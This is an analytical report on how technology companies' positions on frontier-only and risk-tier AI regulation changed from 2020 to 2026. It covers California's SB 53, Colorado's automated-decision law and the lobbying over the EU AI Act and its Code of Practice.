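# How technology industry positions on narrow and broad AI regulation have changed, 2020–2026

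## What are narrow and broad AI rules, and who speaks for the industry?

Most laws that governments have written specifically for AI since about 2020 are of two kinds. Narrow rules, also called frontier-only rules, put duties on the few companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models, usually to prevent a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted biological attack. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is an example. Broad rules, also called risk-tier rules, put duties on many AI systems in many sectors, with stricter duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education or policing. The best known are the rules on high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Technology companies have lobbied for and against both kinds, and some have changed sides within a year or two.

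"Narrow" and "broad" are handy words, but they run together five questions that a company may answer quite differently.

### Five questions under one label

One difference between AI rules is what they regulate. A law can attach duties to a model, meaning a trained network that can do many jobs, or to a use, such as ranking job applicants. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls these model-based and use-based regulation, and argues that duties should instead depend on the company, for instance by applying to any firm that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Dean Ball later advised the White House on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. The EU regulates both models and uses in a single statute, the AI Act. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) warns businesses that the Act treats AI systems and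 general-purpose AI models as separate concepts with separate duties. A company's statement that it supports the Act is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which part.

AI rules also differ in whether they place duties on the developer, which builds a model or system, or the deployer, which uses it on or for people. The two are often supplier and customer, so removing a duty from one tends to shift it to the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that heavy duties on users also hurt model developers, because compliance costs discourage customers from buying.

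A law must also define which companies it covers. Frontier-only laws mostly do so with a threshold for training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, usually set at 10^26. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that compute is fairly easy to measure and tracks capability reasonably well. Because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, the threshold also exempts small developers automatically. But it can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that almost certainly fell below 10^26 and still beat many frontier models at coding. The threshold can also change after a company has endorsed it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend its threshold by itself, while California has only an annual review.

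Laws also differ in which harms they cover. The text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). A biased CV filter could reject a hundred thousand people and still fall far short of that threshold. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, instead focuses on individuals who lose a job, a loan or a home.

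Finally, rules differ in how heavy a duty they impose. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from disclosure, through compulsory risk protocols and independent auditors, to something like nuclear regulation, with operating licences and constant inspection. Liability for damage can be added to any of these.

Coverage and weight vary independently, as four American bills show.

| Bill | What it regulates | Who carries the duty | Companies covered | Harms that count | Weight |
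| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Developers | Any that train such a model | Mass casualties, or over $500 million in damage | Heavy: safety plan, duty of reasonable care, damages |
| California SB 53 (law, 2025) | Models above 10^26 operations | Developers | Fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Over 50 dead or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Light: published safety framework, model reports, incident reports |
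| Texas HB 1709 (proposed 2025) | AI that affects access to jobs, banking, insurance, schooling and the like | Developers, distributors and users | Users exempt if they are small businesses | Discrimination | Heavy: risk plans and impact assessments |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (law, 2026) | Tools that sway decisions on jobs, housing, loans, care and the like | Developers and deployers | No size limit | A refusal, or much worse terms | Light: documents, notices, human review |

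SB 53, though light, does require a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. But the developer writes the framework, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law in the United States requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Colorado's statute is broad and light. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as a lighter-touch regime that still applies across consequential decisions generally. The Texas bill was broad and heavy. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, it might have required a small firm that merely advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advert.

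When a company asks for "targeted" regulation, then, it may want fewer firms covered, fewer harms counted or lighter duties. These are different requests.

### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a software firm with a few hundred staff sells a tool that scores applicants' CVs against the job description and gives the recruiter a shortlist. The tool relies on a language model built by a large laboratory, and the firm rents access to it through a cloud company's platform. An employer buys the tool and starts screening applicants with it.

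In the EU the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked cases, classifies CV-ranking and candidate-scoring tools as high-risk even where a recruiter can override the score, but exempts software that only schedules interviews. Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which the Act calls the provider. *Article 16* of the Act lists them, including a quality management system, a conformity assessment before the product goes on sale, a CE mark and registration. The employer has fewer duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that the system is in use.

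The laboratory also has duties, mostly concerning its model rather than the hiring. It must keep technical documentation ready for the EU's AI Office (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*) and give information to the firms that build on the model (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The vendor and its model supplier must also agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give (European Commission, *Article 25*). A vendor that believes the laboratory is breaking the model rules can complain to the Commission, which described a channel for such complaints in July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

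The laboratory's documentation duties have applied since August 2025. The vendor's and the employer's duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for employment tools to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Schnurr (2026) observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a vendor using a model through a cloud company may have a contract with that company but none with the laboratory, so it is unclear how the information is supposed to pass between the laboratory and the vendor. An employer can also become the provider, and take on all of a provider's obligations, if it skips the vendor, buys a general chatbot and sets it to ranking CVs. The chatbot's maker must then help, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and saying so in the terms of use can save it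 a good deal of money.

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). The vendor of a hiring tool must describe to the employer the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data behind it, and must tell the employer about material updates. The employer must tell applicants about the tool beforehand. If it rejects someone, it has thirty days to explain in plain language what part the tool played, and the applicant can ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law requires no conformity assessment. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, but applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. In that case, the court divides fault between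 vendor and employer, and neither can use a contract to avoid its share.

The laboratory is a "developer" in Colorado only if it designed or marketed its model for use in such decisions. The laboratory has no duties under the new law if someone builds the model into a hiring tool without its actual knowledge.

California's SB 53, by contrast, does not address whether the hiring tool is fair, and it places no duties on the vendor or the employer unless one of them trains its own frontier model. It requires a large laboratory to publish its framework for catastrophic risk, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

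### The companies and their business models

In this example, companies in the same supply chain have rival interests. Model laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling access to models they trained themselves. Frontier-only rules apply to these laboratories and almost no one else; Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that such rules cover five to ten firms in the United States. Broad rules affect the laboratories mainly through their customers, who want documents and assurances. Even so, a separate legal category for the most advanced models is one of the few ideas that industry and government have mostly agreed on, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

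Cloud and platform companies are harder to place because they sit at several points in the chain. Microsoft hosts other firms' models, sells a Copilot assistant built on OpenAI's, and owns LinkedIn, which sells recruiting tools. Google trains frontier models, rents out computing power and sells office software. The position one of these companies takes on a rule may depend on which of its businesses the rule would affect.

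Open-weight developers publish their trained models for anyone to download. Meta did this for years, and France's Mistral and several Chinese firms do it too. Developers cannot see how people use a downloaded model or take it back, so a duty to monitor downstream use is nearly impossible for them to meet. European law gives them partial relief by exempting firms that publish software components under an open-source licence from the written-agreement duty, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

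Vendors of business software, such as SAP, Salesforce and Workday, are in the same position as the hiring-tool firm, but on a larger scale. Risk-tier rules affect them directly, while frontier-only rules mostly do not. They also have a reason to want model-level duties on laboratories, since they depend on the information laboratories give them. Venture capital investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own stakes in many small companies, and they usually complain about what a rule will cost a start-up with no legal department.

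Technology companies do much of their lobbying through trade associations. DigitalEurope works in Brussels, TechNet in Sacramento and other US capitals, and Brasscom in Brasília. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) works in Washington, the states and Brussels. CCIA's *State Legislation* describes its members as a "broad cross section" of communications and technology firms. In such a broad group, members that each want a duty to fall on the other can rarely agree on who should carry it, but they can agree that it should be smaller or take effect later. An association's position is therefore weak evidence of what any one member wants, and a member can remain publicly friendly to a bill that its association opposes.

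### The records and their blind spots

Public letters are the easiest evidence to find, and they are dated and signed, but their signatories write them for an audience. Letters that praise a bill's goals often also ask lawmakers to remove most of its contents. Outsiders cannot tell who drafted a joint letter or which signatory cared about which line. Replies to official consultations are longer and more technical, so they are better evidence of what a company would change. But they follow the questions officials chose to ask, and some consultations let a company keep part of its reply confidential.

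Testimony puts a named person on the record, usually for a few minutes and often on behalf of an association. It can also present a bargain as a consensus. The law firm Reed Smith's *Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026) reports that when Colorado's senators took up SB 26-189 in May 2026, supporters stressed the six months and hundreds of hours that a mixed group of stakeholders had put into it under the governor. The March draft, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), is labeled "Version: KILO", which suggests ten earlier drafts. Readers cannot tell from a bill's text alone who asked for which clause.

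In California and some other states, organisations register a formal position on a bill: support, oppose, or "oppose unless amended", which means they oppose the current text but are open to a changed one. Legislative staff list these organisations in their analyses. The lists are good evidence of which side a company took, but almost no evidence of why. Each position also applies to only one version of a bill, so it can quickly become out of date. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, required audits from 2030 and set its catastrophe threshold at 100 people. The enacted law does not require audits and sets the threshold at 50. A company could oppose the first text and accept the second without changing its views. Federal lobbying filings in the United States list sums of money and bill numbers, but seldom the amendment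 a company wanted.

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal emails, draft amendments and meeting notes that companies never meant to publish, which makes them the best check on other sources. But they cover only records that a public body holds, officials can redact trade secrets, and unrecorded conversations leave nothing to release. Some laws also exempt records in advance, as California's SB 53 does with the incident reports that laboratories send to the state. The public will instead get an anonymised annual summary of those reports, starting in 2027.

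Think tanks and research centres are another channel for industry views. Schnurr's paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels research centre with corporate members, and its opening page lists Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among the members that gave the series "support and/or input". CERRE discussed the drafts with companies, regulators and civil society groups under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. According to the paper, the views are Schnurr's own. No public record shows what, if anything, the three companies asked for in those meetings.

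## What did companies ask for while the EU wrote its AI Act, 2020–2023?

In February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published a White Paper proposing compulsory rules for high-risk AI and hardly any for the rest. An application would count as high-risk if both its sector and its intended use involved significant risks. The Commission took comments until mid-June, and 1,215 companies, campaign groups, public bodies, academics and citizens filled in its questionnaire. The business responses show what companies wanted before there was a draft law.

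### The 2020 consultation

According to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), 55% of business respondents agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. The share was 63% among large companies and 39% among citizens. Large companies were also the least likely to see a need for a new law, at 11%, compared with 41% of small and medium-sized companies. The most common answer from businesses was that existing legislation might have some gaps.

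The Commission's report gives conflicting overall results. According to its text, 43% of all respondents favoured limiting the requirements to high-risk uses and 31% were against, but its chart reverses the figures (30.6% yes, 42.5% no). The text is almost certainly right. Support among both businesses and citizens was well above 30.6%, so a total that low would mean that almost everyone else rejected the limit. The Commission also presents the citizens' 39% as a low figure, which would not make sense if overall support were 30.6%.

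Companies also complained that the definition of high-risk was unclear, and they preferred to assess their own systems. Before there was a bill, they objected to a clause that would have treated recruitment as high-risk in every case.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used the same questionnaire to estimate how strict a law each group wanted overall. It excluded replies from anonymous respondents, private citizens and organisations with no base in the EU, which left 505 replies, 201 of them from companies and business associations. Respondents had rated, from 1 to 5, the importance of six mandatory requirements: good training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules. The paper averaged each respondent's six ratings into a stringency score and used regressions to compare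 the groups.

Businesses scored 4.18, academic institutions 4.54 and NGOs 4.72. So companies wanted a less strict law than NGOs did, but all three groups scored near the top of the scale. Technology firms scored 4.06 and other firms 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). But only 52 of the 201 business respondents were technology firms, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

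A bigger limitation for predicting what came next is that none of the six questions covered who should meet the requirements. A model developer could give human oversight a 5 while assuming its customers would do it. Over the next three years, companies argued much more about who would be responsible for the duties than about whether the duties were worthwhile.

### A draft law organised by use

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) weighed options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI. The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary codes of conduct for everything else, and published the draft AI Act in April 2021. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, puts the share of AI systems that would have counted as high-risk under the draft at 10–15%.

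Business therefore got its main request of 2020. The consultation can't have been the reason, since the White Paper contained the same idea before anyone replied to it. Schyns suggests that companies made their case earlier, through an expert group that advised the Commission and had many industry members.

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. That works well for a tool that ranks CVs but badly for a language model that can rank CVs, write poems and summarise contracts, and so has no particular purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces the mismatch to the White Paper, which reflected academic debates about earlier, more specialised systems. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission at first saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

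Under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, a vendor that built a hiring tool on a laboratory's model would have had to give regulators an account of training data it had never seen, while the laboratory would have had no duties to them. Any fix had to place some duties on the laboratory, and the question was which ones.

### 2022: "not themselves high-risk"

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, first included general-purpose AI in its text in November 2021. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2022, proposed actual requirements. They were lighter than those for high-risk systems, and providers would have checked their own compliance. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the providers of general-purpose systems.

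In 2022, Google, Microsoft and several industry associations argued in similar terms that harm comes from particular uses of AI, and that the maker of a general-purpose system neither chooses the use nor can foresee every one. They said the maker therefore could not meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as managing the risks of the intended purpose, and that the duty should fall on whoever puts the system to a high-risk use. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME, quotes a paper that Google sent to the Commission in the summer of 2022, in which it called such systems "purpose neutral". In a letter to the Czech presidency, which followed the French one, Microsoft and its co-signatories saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI.

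Trade associations repeated the argument. In September, BSA (2022), the lobby group for business software companies, led a joint statement urging lawmakers to reject the new proposals, which it said would put "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said that broad rules on general-purpose systems contradicted the logic of the risk-based approach. DigitalEurope wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract. The US government made much the same case in an unofficial paper it sent to the Czech presidency in September. It warned that some suppliers would find compliance impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

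Some in the industry disagreed. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a brief from the maker of the Firefox browser, argued that original providers and the firms adapting their systems should share the duties. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Schyns that large companies had approached some of its members to sign BSA's letter. It advised them not to, because an exemption for general-purpose systems would leave small European firms with the compliance work. Another network, Allied for Startups, signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but it says they have no vote and that it forms its positions with its start-up members.

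The industry's argument is partly right, because a model developer can't write a risk assessment for a hiring tool that someone else will design next year. But some duties don't depend on how the model is used. The developer can document its training data, test for known failures and tell customers what the model does badly, and often nobody else can. More than 50 institutions and experts made this point in an open letter in April 2023, and added that only developers can change how these models work.

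The claim that developers cannot know how people use their systems was also overstated, and the best evidence of this comes from a developer that lobbied on the same side.

### OpenAI's white paper

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper on the draft Act. Perrigo (2023) made it public the following June in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, after a freedom-of-information request. The paper is unusually useful because it includes proposed wording.

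OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model, was not high-risk "by itself", though people could use it in high-risk ways. The French draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, but withdrew the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI pointed out that this rewards a developer for not checking for misuse, since one that checks will find reasons to expect it and lose the exemption. OpenAI proposed instead to exempt any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

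The criticism of the draft was fair, but the proposed change also suited OpenAI, which said it already did all these things. It said it reviewed customers' sign-ups, banned certain uses and watched for repeated abuse, which it could do because customers used GPT-3 through its own servers. A company with that access knows a fair amount about how people use its model, so the "we cannot know" argument is much stronger for developers who publish their models for download.

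OpenAI had three other requests. First, it wanted lawmakers to drop a provision in a European Parliament draft that would have classed as high-risk any system generating text that readers could mistake for a human's. The provision would have covered GPT-3 immediately, and OpenAI wanted lawmakers to rely instead on a separate duty to label AI-generated content. Second, it wanted to make safety improvements without a new conformity assessment each time, and it offered to undo any change that caused harm. Third, it asked for a shorter list of high-risk uses in hiring and education. It accepted that software used to screen applicants should be high-risk, but wanted to exclude software that helps someone write a job description or that drafts exam questions for a teacher to edit.

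OpenAI wanted its models exempt from the risk-tier rules but was content for those rules to cover customers who built high-risk products. The paper did not ask for special rules on the most powerful models.

According to an official record that Perrigo also obtained, OpenAI raised the same worry at a June 2022 meeting that general-purpose systems would become high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI did not explain there what good regulation would look like.

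By December 2022 the companies had won a delay. The Council agreed that some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide which ones after an impact assessment and a consultation, at least a year and a half later.

### 2023: Parliament invents a category

ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament had not yet settled its position. The Greens and the Left wanted to class any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal group, Renew, wanted original providers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A conservative group, the ECR, wanted no duties on general-purpose systems as such.

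In March 2023 the two members of the European Parliament leading the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Lobbyists' meetings with members peaked that month. Microsoft told the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not … the technology". Fourteen industry organisations, including BSA and the European carmakers' association, asked Parliament to stay close to the Commission's 2021 draft, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*. Associations that had spent years trying to trim the risk tiers were by then defending them, because a law made only of risk tiers would not regulate the models themselves.

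The text Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 dropped the high-risk label for general-purpose systems and created a separate category of "foundation models". According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a report based largely on documents from the Swedish government, developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that their output came from a machine and publish a summary of their copyrighted training material.

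An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the new category. This was a change from September 2022, though an easy one, since a separate category with a short list of duties was far better for OpenAI than the high-risk list. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less accommodating in public. In May 2023, just after asking the US Senate to license the most powerful models, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat.

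The loudest objections now came from Europeans. In May 2023 Cédric O (2023), a former French digital minister, wrote that Parliament's version amounted to a de facto ban on developing large language models in Europe. O was a founding adviser to Mistral AI, a French start-up launched that month to build such models. In June he organised an open letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture capital investor, which about 150 European executives signed. They warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability. According to The Star's *Draft EU artificial intelligence rules could hurt Europe* (2023), they also warned that innovative companies could move abroad and investors could withdraw their money. In the *Open Letter EU AI Act* they asked for a proportionate law that would let Europe join the "technological avant-garde".

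### Autumn 2023: Microsoft and Google part ways

The final text came out of the trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The big American companies sent governments detailed rewrites of the law. Meta's was 134 pages long and showed the company's preferred wording beside the three institutions' versions. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. Microsoft also wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market.

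In early September, Google wrote that the law should cover foundation models only if they were among the most capable and were deployed for high-risk uses. In October, negotiators began to discuss a top tier for "very capable" models, with outside vetting and audits. The Future Society, a policy group, estimated that about ten providers, including Microsoft and Google, would fall into it. On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments an updated position asking them to regulate only the most capable models. A few days later, Google asked them to reject the tier, comparing it to inspecting how a car is made instead of running crash tests.

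Microsoft was asking for something close to a frontier-only rule, which would cover its own largest models and exempt every company's smaller ones. Eleven months earlier, it had signed a letter saying that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory treats the date of Microsoft's request as proof of inside information, because the tier became public only on 17 October. That may be right, but Google's September paper already contained the phrase "most capable foundation models", so the idea was hardly a secret.

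Unlike Microsoft, about fifteen trade associations, including CCIA and BSA, asked negotiators in late September to concentrate on high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. On 18 November the three governments agreed on a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation", as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) translates it, under which developers would have to follow codes of conduct.

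In their *Joint statement* (2023) of 23 November, DigitalEurope and its national members backed the governments' attempt to limit the rules on foundation models to transparency. They wanted the Act to keep its original focus on "high-risk uses, not specific technologies", and said that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". They also warned that putting a single AI product on the market could cost a firm of 50 people well over €300,000.

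Four days later, DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, joined BSA, CCIA and three others in opposing a "highly capable" class of models (*AI Act*, 2023). They did want the Act to add one duty, by formalising how foundation-model providers pass on information about capabilities and limitations to the firms that deploy their models. A separate letter, *Europe needs proportionate regulation to be a leader in AI research* (2023), came from 22 European and national associations, according to SP ČR, the Czech industry confederation. They wanted to confine the rules to general-purpose systems deployed in high-risk applications, and opposed requiring external testing regardless of risk.

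In November 2023, almost all organised industry in Europe preferred risk tiers to frontier rules, partly because the tiers were already in the draft and nobody expected to remove them. Extra duties on models could only raise compliance costs.

### The smaller fight over the high-risk list

Companies that did not build large models cared more about which uses counted as high-risk. Uber told the Commission it was "problematic" to class every AI system used in employment as high-risk without looking at individual cases. Snap objected to listing biometric categorisation.

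Under the 2021 draft, any system in a listed area was automatically high-risk. Parliament's version let a company notify the authorities that its system posed no significant risk and so fell outside the rules. Microsoft supported the exemption but wanted to drop the notification, so that companies would keep their assessments on file and show them only on request. The Commission then drafted conditions under which a company could declare its own system harmless. Over a hundred civil society groups objected that companies would decide whether the law applied to them, and Parliament's own legal service criticised the idea. Negotiators still agreed to it in principle in late October.

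### What the companies got

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Act has two main parts. The first contains the 2021 risk tiers, with bans at the top and the high-risk list below. The second regulates general-purpose models at two levels, which *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains. Every developer of such a model must meet the documentation and information duties already described, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, though open-source developers get partial relief. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold California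 later chose.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the final Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confine heavy requirements to high-risk uses | Most business respondents, 2020 | Granted for AI systems, but models got their own duties |
| No section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft and BSA, 2022 | Refused |
| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | Google and OpenAI, 2022 | Granted |
| Labelling instead of high-risk status for generated content | OpenAI, 2022 | Granted |
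| Leave out software that only assists a human decision | OpenAI, 2022 | Largely granted, with exceptions such as profiling |
| No disclosure about copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | Refused |
| No compulsory independent checks on models | Microsoft and European associations, 2023 | Granted in the Act's text |
| Rules only for the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | Granted for the strict duties only |
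| No tier for "highly capable" models | Google, DigitalEurope and DOT Europe, 2023 | Refused |
| Codes of conduct instead of binding duties | France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Refused, though a code can serve to show compliance |
| A formal duty to inform firms that build on a model | DOT Europe, BSA, CCIA and others, 2023 | Granted |

### Did lobbying cause this result?

In December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding requirements for foundation models, against the wishes of nearly every association that had written to them. Corporate Europe Observatory had concluded a month earlier that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing such requirements, which is wrong as a claim about the whole outcome.

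It is much more plausible that lobbying helped keep general-purpose systems off the high-risk list, which was the companies' first priority in 2022. Parliament abandoned the high-risk label within three months of the lobbying peak in March 2023, and industry had far more meetings with lawmakers than civil society did, which suggests some influence. But conservative and liberal members already opposed the label. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, said it would make many harmless activities high-risk. The label also fit these systems poorly, because the high-risk requirements assume that a system has an intended purpose. Helen Toner, a researcher who sat on OpenAI's board, told Perrigo that the real problem was applying a law organized by use to models with no inherent use. Her board seat is a reason for some caution, but independent legal scholars described the same problem.

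There is evidence of a closer match between what OpenAI asked for and what it got. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, read the white paper for Perrigo and concluded, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets" OpenAI's wishes on systems that only help a human decide. These comments show that OpenAI got what it wanted, but not that its paper was the reason, since other firms were also complaining that the high-risk list was too broad. Parliament's leading members were still trying to put text generators on that list six months after OpenAI had asked them not to, which suggests the paper hadn't persuaded them.

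European developers probably had more influence than American ones in the last two months. In 2022 France, as Council chair, proposed requirements for general-purpose systems, but in November 2023 it was leading the resistance to them. A government in the chair has to broker a compromise, so the 2022 text may not have reflected France's own preference. Still, the most obvious change in between was the founding of Mistral, which raised €105 million four weeks later and had a former minister to speak for it. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a start-up with a similar ambition, and a source in the negotiations told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany was moving towards the French position.

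Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, makes this the main explanation, arguing that lawmakers resisted the American companies until June 2023 and gave way only when smaller European firms, which had more credibility and better access to their governments, joined in. The thesis is persuasive about the autumn of 2023 but not about the earlier period. By June 2023 the Council had postponed the question and Parliament had dropped the high-risk label, and both decisions suited Google and OpenAI. The two camps are also hard to separate, since one of Mistral's large investors was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

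The European developers didn't get what their governments asked for either. The Act set binding duties and a compute threshold, but the Commission estimated at the time that the threshold covered GPT-4, probably Google's Gemini, and no European model.

Industry won a great deal compared with the Greens' amendments, but lost ground compared with the Commission's 2021 draft, which contained no duties for model developers. Lobbying cannot explain why the duties were added, since almost all of it opposed them. ChatGPT is the more likely explanation. Lobbying, together with French, German and Italian industrial policy, better explains why the duties ended up lighter than the high-risk requirements, with no compulsory outside audit, and why the Act left much of their detail to a code of practice that the companies would help write.

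## How have positions on the EU AI Act changed since it became law?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Companies that had lost an argument in 2023 therefore had another chance to win it before the rules began to cost them money. Most large model developers eventually accepted the rules for general-purpose models, while the high-risk rules have still not started.

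### Writing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice fills in details that the Act left open about model developers' duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote its three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of a general-purpose model, while the one on safety and security is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission's AI Office by other means that it complies with the Act.

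The Code has less legal force than a "harmonised" technical standard, which is one the EU has formally adopted. Under the Act, regulators must presume that a company complies if it follows such a standard. Marcelin (2026) notes in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, published by the European Parliament's research service, that the Code creates no such presumption and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write a standard for models.

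The experts were due to finish the Code on 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, according to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025). Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, blame the delay partly on criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. They also describe workshops that only model developers could attend, with no equivalent for civil society, and say that the text became much weaker from draft to draft. As evidence of the weakening, they cite complaints from members of Parliament and campaign groups, which is less convincing than a comparison of the drafts would be. Neither writer is neutral, since Laura Caroli had worked for Brando Benifei, who co-led the bill in Parliament, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that took part in the drafting.

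Two open letters came out just before the Code was published. On 30 June, 33 European start-up founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and said that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in a workable form. On 3 July, 46 chief executives of European companies asked the Commission to pause both the model rules and the high-risk rules for two years. The Commission refused, and the model rules took effect on schedule.

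Caroli and Uuk replied that the model rules were workable. The duties are in the Act, which companies had been able to read since mid-2024, and a developer can comply without using the Code. The strictest duties apply to only a handful of companies, many of which had already published safety frameworks under voluntary commitments. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the largest laboratories, had acknowledged that the Code, then still a draft, largely matched industry practice. This is a good answer on safety but a weaker one on transparency and copyright, where Caroli and Uuk themselves thought the companies' existing frameworks fell short.

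### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed reported on it.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, saying it would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI.

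Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said it "supports AI safety" but criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Its choice is a little surprising because the chapter it accepted, which applies only to frontier developers, is the strictest of the three. The two chapters it rejected apply to every developer of general-purpose models, and one covers copyright, an area where Google, Microsoft and Meta had also resisted rules in 2023.

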